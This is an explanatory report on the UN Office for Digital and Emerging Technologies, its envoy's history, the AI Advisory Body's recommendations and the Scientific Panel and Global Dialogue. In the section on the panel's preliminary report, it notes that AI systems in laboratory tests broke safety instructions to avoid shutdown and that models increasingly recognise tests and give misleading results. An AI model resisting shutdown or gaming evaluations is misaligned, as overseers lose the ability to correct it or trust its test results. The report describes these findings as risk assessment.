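# The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and the Technology Envoy

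## What is the office, and how did it come about?

The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) is a small United Nations office that works on international cooperation on digital technology, including artificial intelligence. It opened on 1 January 2025 and took over the work of the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (OSET, or the Envoy's office), which dated from 2021. Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian diplomat who also led the Envoy's office, leads ODET and reports to the Secretary-General, the UN's chief official. ODET's *Leadership* page lists Gill as Under-Secretary-General and Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies, though the press and the UN still often write "Envoy on Technology". ODET lists its locations as New York, Geneva and Valencia in Spain.

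### The UN bodies around the office

ODET is part of the Secretariat, the UN staff who work under the Secretary-General and carry out member states' decisions. The 193 member states make those decisions in the General Assembly, where each has one vote. The Assembly approves the UN's budget, so it can create an office and fund it, but its resolutions on AI do not bind governments.

Much of the UN's technical work happens outside the Secretariat, in 15 specialised agencies with their own members and budgets. These include the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the education and science body UNESCO, the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization. All four had digital programmes before ODET existed. Their heads meet the Secretary-General on a coordination board that dates from 1946, but the Secretary-General cannot give them orders.

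ODET advises and coordinates but does not regulate. Advising means giving decision-makers information and options. Coordinating means getting bodies with their own authority to share plans and avoid duplicating work, which succeeds only if they agree to it. Regulating would mean setting rules that others must obey, with penalties for those who don't. Secretariat officials told the budget advisory committee (ACABQ), the experts who examine the Secretary-General's spending requests before member states decide on them, that ODET would focus on "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight". The phrase appears in the committee's report, the United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), which is also the fullest official account of the office's origins.

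### From a strategy to an envoy

The post of technology envoy was the idea of the Secretary-General, António Guterres, and governments endorsed it only later. In a 2018 strategy on new technologies, which covered AI, robotics, materials science, social networking and biotechnology, Guterres announced that he intended to appoint an envoy. An expert group, the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, published a report in June 2019, and Guterres responded in 2020 with a Road Map for Digital Cooperation. According to the United Nations budget committee, the report and the Road Map together set out what the envoy would do. The Road Map covered internet access, human rights online, digital trust and security, and "digital public goods", meaning software, data and similar resources that anyone may use.

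Guterres told the Internet Governance Forum in 2019 that he would soon appoint a technology envoy. The appointment took more than a year, and the selection process drew complaints. Civil-society groups published a joint paper asking for an open process, but the UN issued no open call for candidates, as Global Partners Digital's *Will the UN Step Up Transparency on the Tech Envoy Selection Process?* recounts. On 22 January 2021 Guterres chose Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile, a long-serving UN official. The United Nations' announcement, *Secretary-General Appoints Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile as Envoy on Technology*, tasked the envoy with leading the Road Map's implementation and "complementing" the work of other UN bodies.

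Hochschild served for less than two weeks. That January, Nichols reported for Reuters that three women had filed complaints of harassment and abuse of authority with the UN's internal investigators before the appointment. The UN placed Hochschild on leave within days. Guterres's spokesman said the Secretary-General had learned of the complaints only on 27 January, but correspondence seen by Reuters showed that staff in his executive office had known since December that one of the women planned to complain. Hochschild denied wrongdoing and later challenged the investigators' findings, according to PassBlue's *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be Underway* (2021).

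The case ended a year later. On 26 January 2022, the spokesman confirmed at the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* that the internal process was complete and that Hochschild no longer worked for the UN. The official phrase was "separated from service". Lederer reported for the Associated Press, in *UN terminates tech chief after sexual harassment claims*, that Guterres had dismissed him. The UN has kept the investigators' findings confidential, so only the accusations, the denial and the outcome are public.

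In the meantime Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an assistant secretary-general in the UN's economic and social department, ran the office as acting envoy alongside an existing job. PassBlue reported in October 2021 that the office had three other staff and got most of its money from European countries and foundations. The UN could not name a successor while the investigation was open. Guterres appointed Gill on 10 June 2022, according to the United Nations' *Highlights of the Noon Briefing by Stephane Dujarric* (2022), and Gill took up the post in mid-July. By then the UN had gone almost a year and a half without a permanent technology envoy.

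### Gill's background and views

Gill came to technology policy through arms control. The World Economic Forum's profile *Amandeep Singh Gill* lists a degree in electronics, a doctorate on how states learn about nuclear matters in multilateral forums, and Indian foreign service postings in Tehran, Colombo and Geneva. Gill headed the foreign ministry's disarmament division from 2013 to 2016, then became India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva.

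While in Geneva, Gill chaired a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. The group worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and agreed non-binding guiding principles in August 2018. Gill then became executive director of the secretariat of the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, running the staff behind the 2019 report that helped define the envoy's job. Gill next worked on a Geneva-based research project on digital health and AI before becoming envoy. As envoy, Gill also sat on the High-level Advisory Body on AI, the expert group that drew up proposals for Guterres in 2023 and 2024.

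In *5 Questions for…Amandeep Singh Gill*, a 2025 interview on the German development-policy site BMZ Digital, Gill argued for a UN role in AI because national rules alone leave gaps. Gill pointed out that a single web page may travel across servers in several countries, through cables with various owners and under different legal systems. Digital inequality and the concentration of AI in a few hands also cross borders. Gill conceded that there is "no shortage of dialogues and documents on AI governance". In Gill's view, however, developing countries have often had no part in them, and governments have not agreed on how to put principles into practice or how to make one country's rules work with another's. Gill wanted room for "diverse regulatory approaches" rather than a single world rulebook.

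The point about borders shows that some international arrangement is necessary, but not that the UN should provide it, since smaller groups of rich countries also coordinate AI policy. The point about missing countries is a stronger argument for the UN in particular, because almost every state is a member. It supports a forum and help for poorer countries, which is roughly what Gill asks for, better than it supports a regulator.

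By July 2026, when Gill spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, the emphasis had moved further towards practical help. According to Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026), republished from a Chinese telecoms newspaper, Gill said that AI investment worldwide was approaching a trillion dollars that year and named three priorities. Countries should train people and start with projects that bring quick results, such as MAZU, a Chinese early-warning tool for disasters. They should also turn the experience of developing countries that have built data centres into models that others can copy, covering budgets, technical choices and suppliers. In *AI capacity building should put people and dignity first*, Gill (2026) added that nobody should judge a UN-backed network for building AI skills by comparing its funding with what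 companies spend, and that its value lay in countries learning from each other instead of waiting for outside help.

Gill was much less specific about severe risks. BMZ Digital's interviewer raised a warning by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that a wave of new technology could overwhelm societies that set no limits. Gill replied that AI's risks and benefits were "both immense and multifaceted" and that governance was essential, then turned to fragmented rules and the absence of the global South. Gill listed the balance between present and future harms among the disputed questions, without taking a side. The interview and the two accounts from Shanghai include no comment from Gill on people losing control of AI systems, or on AI helping someone build a weapon capable of mass killing. A separate group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is formally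 responsible for assessing AI's risks.

### Paragraph 72 and resolution 79/258

Until the end of 2024, the Envoy's office existed by decision of the Secretary-General and relied on donors for funding. Member states changed that through the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital cooperation that they adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future.

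In paragraph 72 of the Compact, as reproduced in the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10*, member states asked the Secretary-General to consult them and then submit a proposal for an office, rather than creating one themselves. The new office was to build on the Envoy's office, absorb its activities and resources, and "facilitate system-wide coordination, working closely with existing mechanisms". Member states also asked for details of its functions, structure, location, staff and funding, and how its mandate would come up for renewal.

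Guterres submitted the proposal within weeks, and the budget advisory committee questioned Secretariat officials about it. The UN already had several coordinating bodies, including a group on the information society with 39 member agencies and the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which ITU and UNESCO had supported since 2020. The officials answered that none of these bodies had a mandate broad enough to coordinate work on the whole Compact. They also expected the office to give small delegations a "first port of call" in the UN system and UN agencies an "honest broker". The committee was only partly persuaded. In its report of 16 December 2024, it called for a fuller map of the existing groups, to avoid duplication, and recommended that the office start small.

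The Assembly accepted that advice and created ODET in resolution 79/258, a long budget resolution that also covers such things as conference rooms in Nairobi. Section X of the United Nations draft, which the Assembly adopted unchanged, approves the office in one sentence and moves six existing posts from donor funding to the regular budget, which all member states must pay into. The section sets no expiry date and doesn't list the office's functions, which come from Guterres's proposal and from what officials told the committee.

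The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 24 December 2024, according to its library record, UN General Assembly's *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2025* (2024). The UN issued the document on 31 December, and the office began work the next day, which explains why UN pages give different dates. The page that tracks paragraph 72 dates the resolution to 31 December 2024, and UN ODET writes that the Assembly established the office on 1 January 2025.

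### Five functions

UN ODET's *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025), the press release for the office's opening, lists five areas of work. Most of the examples below come from UN ODET's *News and Resources* page, and two date from the time of the Envoy's office.

1. Advising the UN's senior leaders on trends in technology. Outsiders see little of this advice. One visible product is Guterres's policy brief of May 2023 on the planned Compact, for which the Envoy's office helped to map the international bodies that already dealt with digital issues. Guterres used the map to point out overlaps, and gaps in newer fields such as the governance of data.
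2. Speaking for digital cooperation and serving as a contact point for governments, companies and civil society. In July 2026 ODET and the African Telecommunications Union announced a joint effort to build up AI skills and digital public infrastructure in Africa. The latter means shared systems such as digital identity and payments.
3. Bringing governments and others together to discuss policy. UN Open Source Week, held at UN headquarters in June 2025, gathered people who work on openly available software and public digital systems.
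4. Strengthening coordination among UN bodies. In 2021 the Envoy's office and the economic and social department surveyed more than 40 UN entities and collected over 500 entries on their digital projects. The Envoy's office then used the results to choose work that others were not doing.
5. Supporting the follow-up of the Compact. ODET tracks what has become of the commitments in the text, and its publications include the Secretary-General's report on voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity-building in developing countries, which the Compact had requested. Its support for the Scientific Panel and for the Global Dialogue, the UN's yearly meeting on AI governance, also belongs here.

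The first three functions carried over from the Envoy's office. Secretariat officials presented the other two as additions, but coordination was hardly new, since the Envoy's office had spent 2021 and 2022 mainly coordinating the Road Map. The clearest change in ODET's remit was the Compact, which gave the office a text to work from that governments had agreed.

None of the five functions includes the power to make or enforce a rule. ODET cannot license an AI model, compel a developer to hand over information or fine a company. It cannot direct ITU or UNESCO, or commit a government to anything. Member states negotiate and adopt the UN's texts on AI. ODET can supply them with research, arrange meetings and press for cooperation, but governments, agencies and companies are free to ignore it.

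## What did the UN's AI advisers propose, and what did governments accept?

On 19 September 2024, the Advisory Body published seven recommendations on AI. Three days later, member states adopted the Compact, in which they committed to two of the recommendations, a scientific panel and a global dialogue. They took up the other five in looser or altered forms.

### How the Advisory Body worked

Guterres first suggested an advisory body on AI in the 2020 Road Map, but did not convene one until 26 October 2023, when he appointed it for 12 months. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* puts the membership at 39 people from 33 countries. Guterres selected them from more than 2,000 nominations from member states and a public call. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president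 at Google. Other members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI's extreme risks.

All members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI served in a personal capacity, so their conclusions do not commit their employers or governments. They called their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point in it.

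The Envoy's office housed the group's small secretariat, which donors paid for. Its staff ran two surveys for the members and drew up the invitation lists, partly from their own contacts. Gill was a member of the group, and the Envoy's office also had an interest in the outcome because one of the seven recommendations was to create a new AI office in the UN Secretariat.

The members met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore. Their interim report, published in December 2023, set out principles and possible functions for international AI governance. They presented it to member states in January 2024, then held 18 thematic sessions with more than 500 experts, on subjects from agriculture to military uses of AI, and received over 250 written submissions. The United Nations (2024) announced the final report on 19 September.

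### What the advisers thought was missing

Like Gill, the advisers worried more about the countries that had no part in existing documents on AI governance than about a lack of such documents. They checked which countries had joined seven international initiatives from outside the UN, including the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul AI safety summits and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none.

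The list of seven countries means little, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement and only G7 members could have a full score. The figure of 118 is more informative, because it included 48 of 54 African states and none of the 29 countries in the UN's Western group.

The advisers called this a representation gap and also identified gaps in coordination and implementation. Coordination was poor even inside the UN, where 44 entities reported 50 documents on AI governance in a February 2024 survey, but no overall strategy connected them. Implementation was poor because many countries lacked the money, skills and computing power to act on what they had agreed.

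### The seven recommendations

1. A scientific panel, to narrow the gap in knowledge between the companies that build advanced AI and everyone else. Its 30 to 50 unpaid experts would review existing research and publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks. They would also issue quarterly digests on AI for development, and extra reports when new dangers emerged.
2. A policy dialogue, open to the countries missing from other forums. Governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. Governments could also use it to share, voluntarily, AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.
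3. A standards exchange, to bring order to a growing pile of technical standards. The advisers counted 117 AI-related standards by mid-2024, against 3 in 2018, yet standards bodies had no agreed definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency". The exchange would keep a register and identify gaps, but wouldn't write standards itself.
4. A capacity development network, linking training centres in every region. Officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs would get teaching, data and computing power through it. According to the advisers, none of the 100 top computing clusters that could train large AI models was in a developing country, though they admitted that their list was only a rough proxy.
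5. A global fund, for countries that would still be unable to afford these things. The advisers estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donations in kind. They wanted to secure a minimum for poorer countries and did not promise access to the most advanced computing.
6. A global data framework, covering the data used to train AI. It would offer shared definitions, standards on where data come from, and model contracts for sharing them. The advisers were worried about missing data as well as misused data: about half of the leading health data sets came from a dozen organisations, all but two of them in North America.
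7. An AI office in the Secretariat, to support the other six and advise the Secretary-General. It would be small, with some staff on loan from UN agencies, and would concentrate on civilian AI. One early priority would be to help governments compare the risk thresholds and safety frameworks used in different countries.

The case for the network and the fund rested partly on a survey of 121 experts that the Envoy's office ran in August 2024. About 46% thought AI was likely to bring major progress on the UN's development goals in richer countries within three years, but only 21% thought so for poorer ones. The survey asked only about benefits, so both figures may be too high, but this is less likely to explain the gap between them.

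### The survey of experts on risk

The better-known survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, ran from 13 to 25 May 2024. The Envoy's office invited people from its networks and the Advisory Body's, then added others, especially from under-represented regions. The 348 respondents came from 68 countries. Half were nationals of countries in the Western group, about a fifth were American, and 127 reported technical expertise in training or developing AI. Respondents rated their concern about 14 kinds of harm on a five-point scale.

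Overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. The shares for particular harms were:

| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
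| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |

Fewer than half of respondents were as concerned about AI systems acting autonomously in unintended ways, including loss of human control and deception by AI agents. The same was true of unintended interactions among several AI systems. Respondents from outside the Western group were more worried about loss of control and similar failures than those within it, with an average score of 3.28 compared with 2.95. Women were more concerned than men about all 14 harms.

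The organisers did not draw a random sample, so these figures describe a well-connected group of experts rather than the whole field. A bigger limitation is the survey's 18-month horizon, which ended in November 2025. Someone who expected AI to escape human control in 2035 could consistently have answered "not concerned". The survey is reasonable evidence of what experts found most pressing in mid-2024, but weak evidence about severe longer-term risks. The advisers chose to concentrate on near-term risks and opportunities, and said they did not know how AI would develop.

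### Why the advisers did not propose an AI agency

Guterres's terms of reference allowed the group to propose a new international agency for AI, but the members decided against it for the time being. After their consultations, they concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Some respondents also pointed out that governments would first need a treaty setting out the obligations an agency would check. The advisers therefore looked for what the UN could achieve within about a year.

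The advisers also doubted that existing agencies were a good model for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) polices particular materials, and states control much of what is needed to make them. AI has far more uses, companies hold much of the capability, and the advisers expected weaponised AI to be inexpensive to build and easy to hide. Civil aviation has global safety rules, but civilian planes are easier to separate from military ones than civilian AI is from military AI.

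They thought stronger powers might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI listed three possible thresholds:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which the advisers did not see in the AI systems of 2024.

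A future agency might then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify that states were keeping their obligations and coordinate emergency responses.

The advisers did not name anyone to judge when AI had crossed a threshold. They suggested that the scientific panel could commission research on the question and that governments could report incidents at the policy dialogue, but member states would decide whether to start building an agency. This is awkward because the advisers also warned that AI systems are so fast, autonomous and opaque that waiting for a threat to emerge might make any response too late.

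### How governments negotiated the Compact

The Compact grew out of a 2020 pledge by member states to improve digital cooperation, which Guterres followed with proposals in the 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. The Envoy's office contributed to the 2023 policy brief that preceded the talks. In 2024 the ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations and produced successive drafts. They also consulted companies and civil society, including at an online session on 22 August that UN ODET lists. Governments decided the final wording.

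The emphasis of the opening paragraphs changed during drafting. In the first draft, which Digital Watch reproduces, governments would have promised to address the "misuse and missed use" of digital technologies. By the May 2024 revision, also on Digital Watch, the drafters had added a passage on countries with "pressing development needs and limited resources". In the adopted text, governments keep that passage and then acknowledge new risks from emerging technologies, "some of which are not yet fully known".

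The opposition was mainly about sovereignty. On the day of adoption, Russia proposed an amendment to the wider Pact for the Future that would have stopped the UN from intervening in states' domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it. Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua, Sudan and Syria voted with Russia. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote, and Argentina later dissociated itself from it.

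It is hard to say how much of the Compact's AI section came from the advisers. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Scientific Panel "the direct product" of their recommendation. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the recommendations as "inspiration" for the Compact. This more cautious description fits the dates better, because the final report appeared only three days before the Compact was adopted. Still, negotiators had the interim report and regular briefings, and the Compact mentions the advisers' proposed fund by name. Others had similar ideas. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) recall in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that their own organisation had suggested an international panel to the advisers.

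### What the Compact contains on AI

Governments made their main commitments in paragraph 56 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. They agreed to establish a scientific panel "with balanced geographic representation" to assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities, and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside existing UN meetings. They left the panel's size, the selection of its members and the frequency of the dialogue to later negotiations, which ended in August 2025 with the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

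The text's safety commitments are general. Governments endorsed a "risk-based approach" and promised to promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems. They did not define an unacceptable risk, require tests before a model's release or ban any kind of system. They also left out the advisers' thresholds for stronger powers and their proposal to share information about incidents. In a separate part of the Compact, on false information, governments called on companies to build safeguards into the training of AI models and to label AI-generated material, but set no penalty for refusing. The whole Compact applies only outside the military domain.

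Governments called on the existing standards bodies to work together. To build capacity, they encouraged partnerships to provide training, open AI models, data and computing power, especially for developing countries. In paragraph 63 they asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" that would take the advisers' proposed fund into account, but they did not commit anyone to pay.

In another part of the text, governments asked the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data governance in general, as far as it concerns development. The advisers had concentrated on training data for AI and had suggested starting with a body such as the UN's trade law commission.

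### The recommendations and their results

By late 2026 the two firm commitments, the panel and the Global Dialogue, were both operating. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, and the first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. The panel presented a preliminary report the same day, warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Hickok and colleagues report that Guterres also announced a capacity-building network and a Global Fund for AI at the Dialogue.

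| Recommendation | What governments did in the Compact | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Adopted, without the quarterly digests | 40 members in office; preliminary report published |
| Policy dialogue | Adopted, without a set frequency or incident sharing | First meeting held; yearly instead of twice a year |
| Standards exchange | Weakened to a call for standards bodies to cooperate | The work remains with those bodies |
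| Capacity network | Weakened to encouragement of partnerships | Guterres announced a network in July 2026 |
| Global fund | Weakened to a request for voluntary financing options | Guterres announced a fund in July 2026 |
| AI data framework | Replaced by a working group on data governance | Report due to the Assembly by September 2027 |
| AI office | Broadened to an office for all digital cooperation | ODET opened in January 2025 |

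Governments dropped none of the seven proposals outright. They were most willing to commit where the result would be a report or a meeting, and least willing where it might cost money or affect who controls data. The table doesn't prove that the advisers caused each result. Secretary-General Guterres, for instance, made his announcements on his own initiative, almost two years after the Compact.

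### Criticisms of the plan

Some critics thought the plan too weak. During the consultations, some participants asked for a new body with "muscle and teeth" that would do more than coordinate, but none of the seven recommendations would have created one. The advisers answered that institutions without a treaty can still have influence, and cited the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental group that fights money-laundering. That group reviews each country's performance, and a bad result damages the country's reputation, but the advisers proposed no such reviews for AI.

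Their point about political appetite has held up better. In September 2026 Guterres called for work on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. President Donald Trump told the same Assembly session that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A proposal for an enforcement agency would have faced that opposition. This explains why the advisers asked for less, but it doesn't show that their proposals are enough to deal with the risks.

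Duplication was another concern. The OECD already worked on AI policy, governments were meeting at AI summits, and the United Kingdom had commissioned an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The advisers replied that none of these included every country, and that even the summits' membership kept changing. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 but not the Seoul statement six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand did the reverse. This is a good argument for a universal dialogue but a less convincing one for a second scientific report, because sponsorship by more governments may make its findings more widely accepted but does not make them more accurate. The Envoy's office and the OECD announced closer cooperation on the day the Compact was adopted, which may limit the overlap.

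Critics also objected that the Compact would centralise digital policy at UN headquarters in New York. In July 2024 a group of internet pioneers, including Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, warned in an open letter that parts of the draft could make internet governance more centralised. On the internet, the critics largely got the assurances they wanted in the final text. Governments reaffirmed that companies, engineers and civil society share in running the internet, and kept the Internet Governance Forum as the main place to discuss how it is run. They also recognised the roles of ITU, UNESCO and other agencies.

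The advisers wanted some centralisation on AI, with the UN speaking "with one voice" through an office close to the Secretary-General. The budget advisory committee saw the risk of too narrow a base and pointed to the need for a presence in the UN's regional commissions, in a passage reprinted in CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. But ODET cannot direct the agencies, which limits how far it can centralise UN policy on AI.

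## What part does the office have in the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue?

ODET coordinates the Scientific Panel's secretariat, although governments left the office out of the resolution that created the panel. Its staff handle logistics, raise money and publicise the panel's work, but have no authority over its findings. In the Global Dialogue, governments make the main decisions.

### What resolution 79/325 set up

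General Assembly resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, gave the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess existing research instead of doing their own, and publish one report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members can tell governments what the evidence shows but not which policy to adopt. They can also issue shorter briefs on single themes. Their co-chairs update the Assembly and hear its views up to twice a year.

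In the same resolution, the UN General Assembly required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members to keep doing so. It did not require anyone to publish the disclosures. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot join.

The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its listed topics include safe AI systems, human oversight, open-source software and the shortage of computing power in developing countries. The Dialogue and the Scientific Panel are both limited to non-military AI. The Assembly may decide in 2027 whether they continue.

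### What changed in the drafts

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations and issued five drafts before the final text. The civil-society project CADE tracked the drafts. The plan in March 2025 was for two committees of experts and a secretariat that drew on three named UN bodies, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The May draft gave governments much more influence. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a new "Plenary on AI", an arm of the General Assembly that would have met twice a year, commented on the panel's work and helped to elect the committee that picked the panel's members. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* shows that both the Plenary and the committee had been dropped by 4 June.

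| 2025 text | Who chooses the experts | UN bodies named for the secretariat |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20; Assembly elects another 40 | ODET, ITU, UNESCO |
| 15 May | A committee of 20; states nominate and elect half of it | ODET, ITU, UNESCO |
| 4 June | Secretary-General proposes 40; Assembly appoints them | None |
| 26 August (final) | Secretary-General proposes 40; Assembly appoints them | Inter-Agency Working Group on AI |

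The Secretary-General gained the most from these changes. The list has exactly as many names as the panel has seats, so the Assembly can approve or reject it but cannot choose from a wider pool.

Governments also argued over whether the Dialogue should lead to a negotiated text. A late-June draft called for an Assembly resolution on AI governance, and the July draft called for a declaration. Under the final version, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will only consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* calls this the most significant change from the July draft.

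The limit to non-military AI became stricter. The June draft says that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI (UN General Assembly, 2025), but by July UN General Assembly negotiators had extended the limit to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. The rule on conflicts of interest also became stricter after the General Assembly's draft of 4 June, which only "encourages" candidates to disclose them.

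### Who runs the secretariat?

In paragraph 10 of the final resolution, governments asked the Secretary-General to arrange "appropriate Secretariat support" for both bodies "within existing resources and mandates". The support was to draw on the whole UN system, including the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. The phrase about existing resources meant that governments provided no new posts or money.

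In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026), Tony Oweke writes that member states were "unwilling to vest secretariat support" in ODET and preferred the broader expertise of the working group. Oweke adds that they wanted to confine the UN to administration and logistics, partly because its agencies compete for mandates and donations. Oweke is well informed, having represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, but not neutral, since that bloc wanted governments to have more influence over the panel.

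The drafts partly support this account. ODET's name disappeared in June, but so did those of ITU and UNESCO, so governments may simply have wanted a vaguer text. The final wording is better evidence, because it added a mention of the group that ITU and UNESCO serve but did not restore ODET's name.

Civil-society groups complained instead that too few UN bodies were involved. Access Now's *Submission on Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had already called for several UN agencies to form the secretariat instead of one. After the March draft, Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* objected that ODET, ITU and UNESCO were too narrow a group and that the UN's human rights office had no clear role. The letter asked for more bodies to be included but did not ask for ODET to be removed.

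ODET ended up with the leading role anyway. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, Gill and ODET coordinate the panel's secretariat, which also includes people from ITU and UNESCO. The panel's first report, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), has a staff list that shows how they divided the work:

- Gill is the coordinator, and eight other ODET staff handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications.
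- Nine rapporteurs come from elsewhere in the UN: three from UNESCO, two each from ITU and the human rights office, and one each from the industrial development organisation and the peace operations department.
- Three people from the United Nations University help with editing and drafting. They answer to the panel on the content of what they write.

This is consistent with paragraph 10, because ODET is part of the Secretariat and other UN bodies contribute. It fits less well with the purely administrative role that Oweke describes. According to the UN, the secretariat can give "substantive support" if the panel asks for it, but the UN cannot direct the scientific work or approve the findings. The lack of new funding makes ODET more important, because its staff have been given the job of finding donors.

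### Choosing the 40 experts

The UN ran an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each of the 40 seats. The UN's FAQ lists the selection criteria as expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions, women and men, and richer and poorer countries, but it does not identify who applied them. Guterres announced the nominees on 4 February 2026, according to Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026). They were 19 women and 21 men, including two Americans and two Chinese.

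Eight days later the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted against the appointments, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Another 72 member states did not vote.

The US representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" strategic technologies. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, regretted the call for a vote. Spain's representative replied that AI needs governance frameworks "that no State can build by itself". China asked the panel to prioritize capacity-building.

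The panel is not allowed to recommend policies, so the charge of regulation does not fit it. That charge would have been more plausible against the negotiated resolution on AI governance proposed in the June draft, but governments had already dropped the proposal.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee. It said the nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly appointed the nominee with the rest of the list.

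### The preliminary report

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, won the 2018 Turing Award, and Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Spain had offered to host the first in-person meeting. The members met in person for three days, held more than 60 online meetings, and published their preliminary report on 1 July.

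The experts were much more direct about severe risks than Gill has been. They warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results, which weakens the evaluations meant to catch such behaviour. The experts added that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and that some forecasters expect this to speed up progress and make control even harder.

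On deliberate misuse, the evidence was strongest for cyberattacks. Advanced models helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025, but attackers could use the same skill. Studies also show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but the panel listed the size of this danger among the questions that scientists cannot yet answer with confidence.

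The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time they have it. Part of the difficulty is that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results companies choose to share.

The report depends on such results, as Tucker, Dignum and other researchers at Umeå University in Sweden point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026), a critique published two days after the first Dialogue opened. The report's section on cyberattacks, for instance, cites Anthropic's announcement of its own programme. The Firefox figures are harder to dismiss, because they count bugs that engineers fixed.

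The members described their report as "a broad consensus" that none of them had to endorse in full, and they did not try to cover every risk. They also had to leave out military AI, including the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. This is a large omission, because states' use of AI in armed conflict ranked near the top of experts' concerns in the 2024 survey by the Envoy's office.

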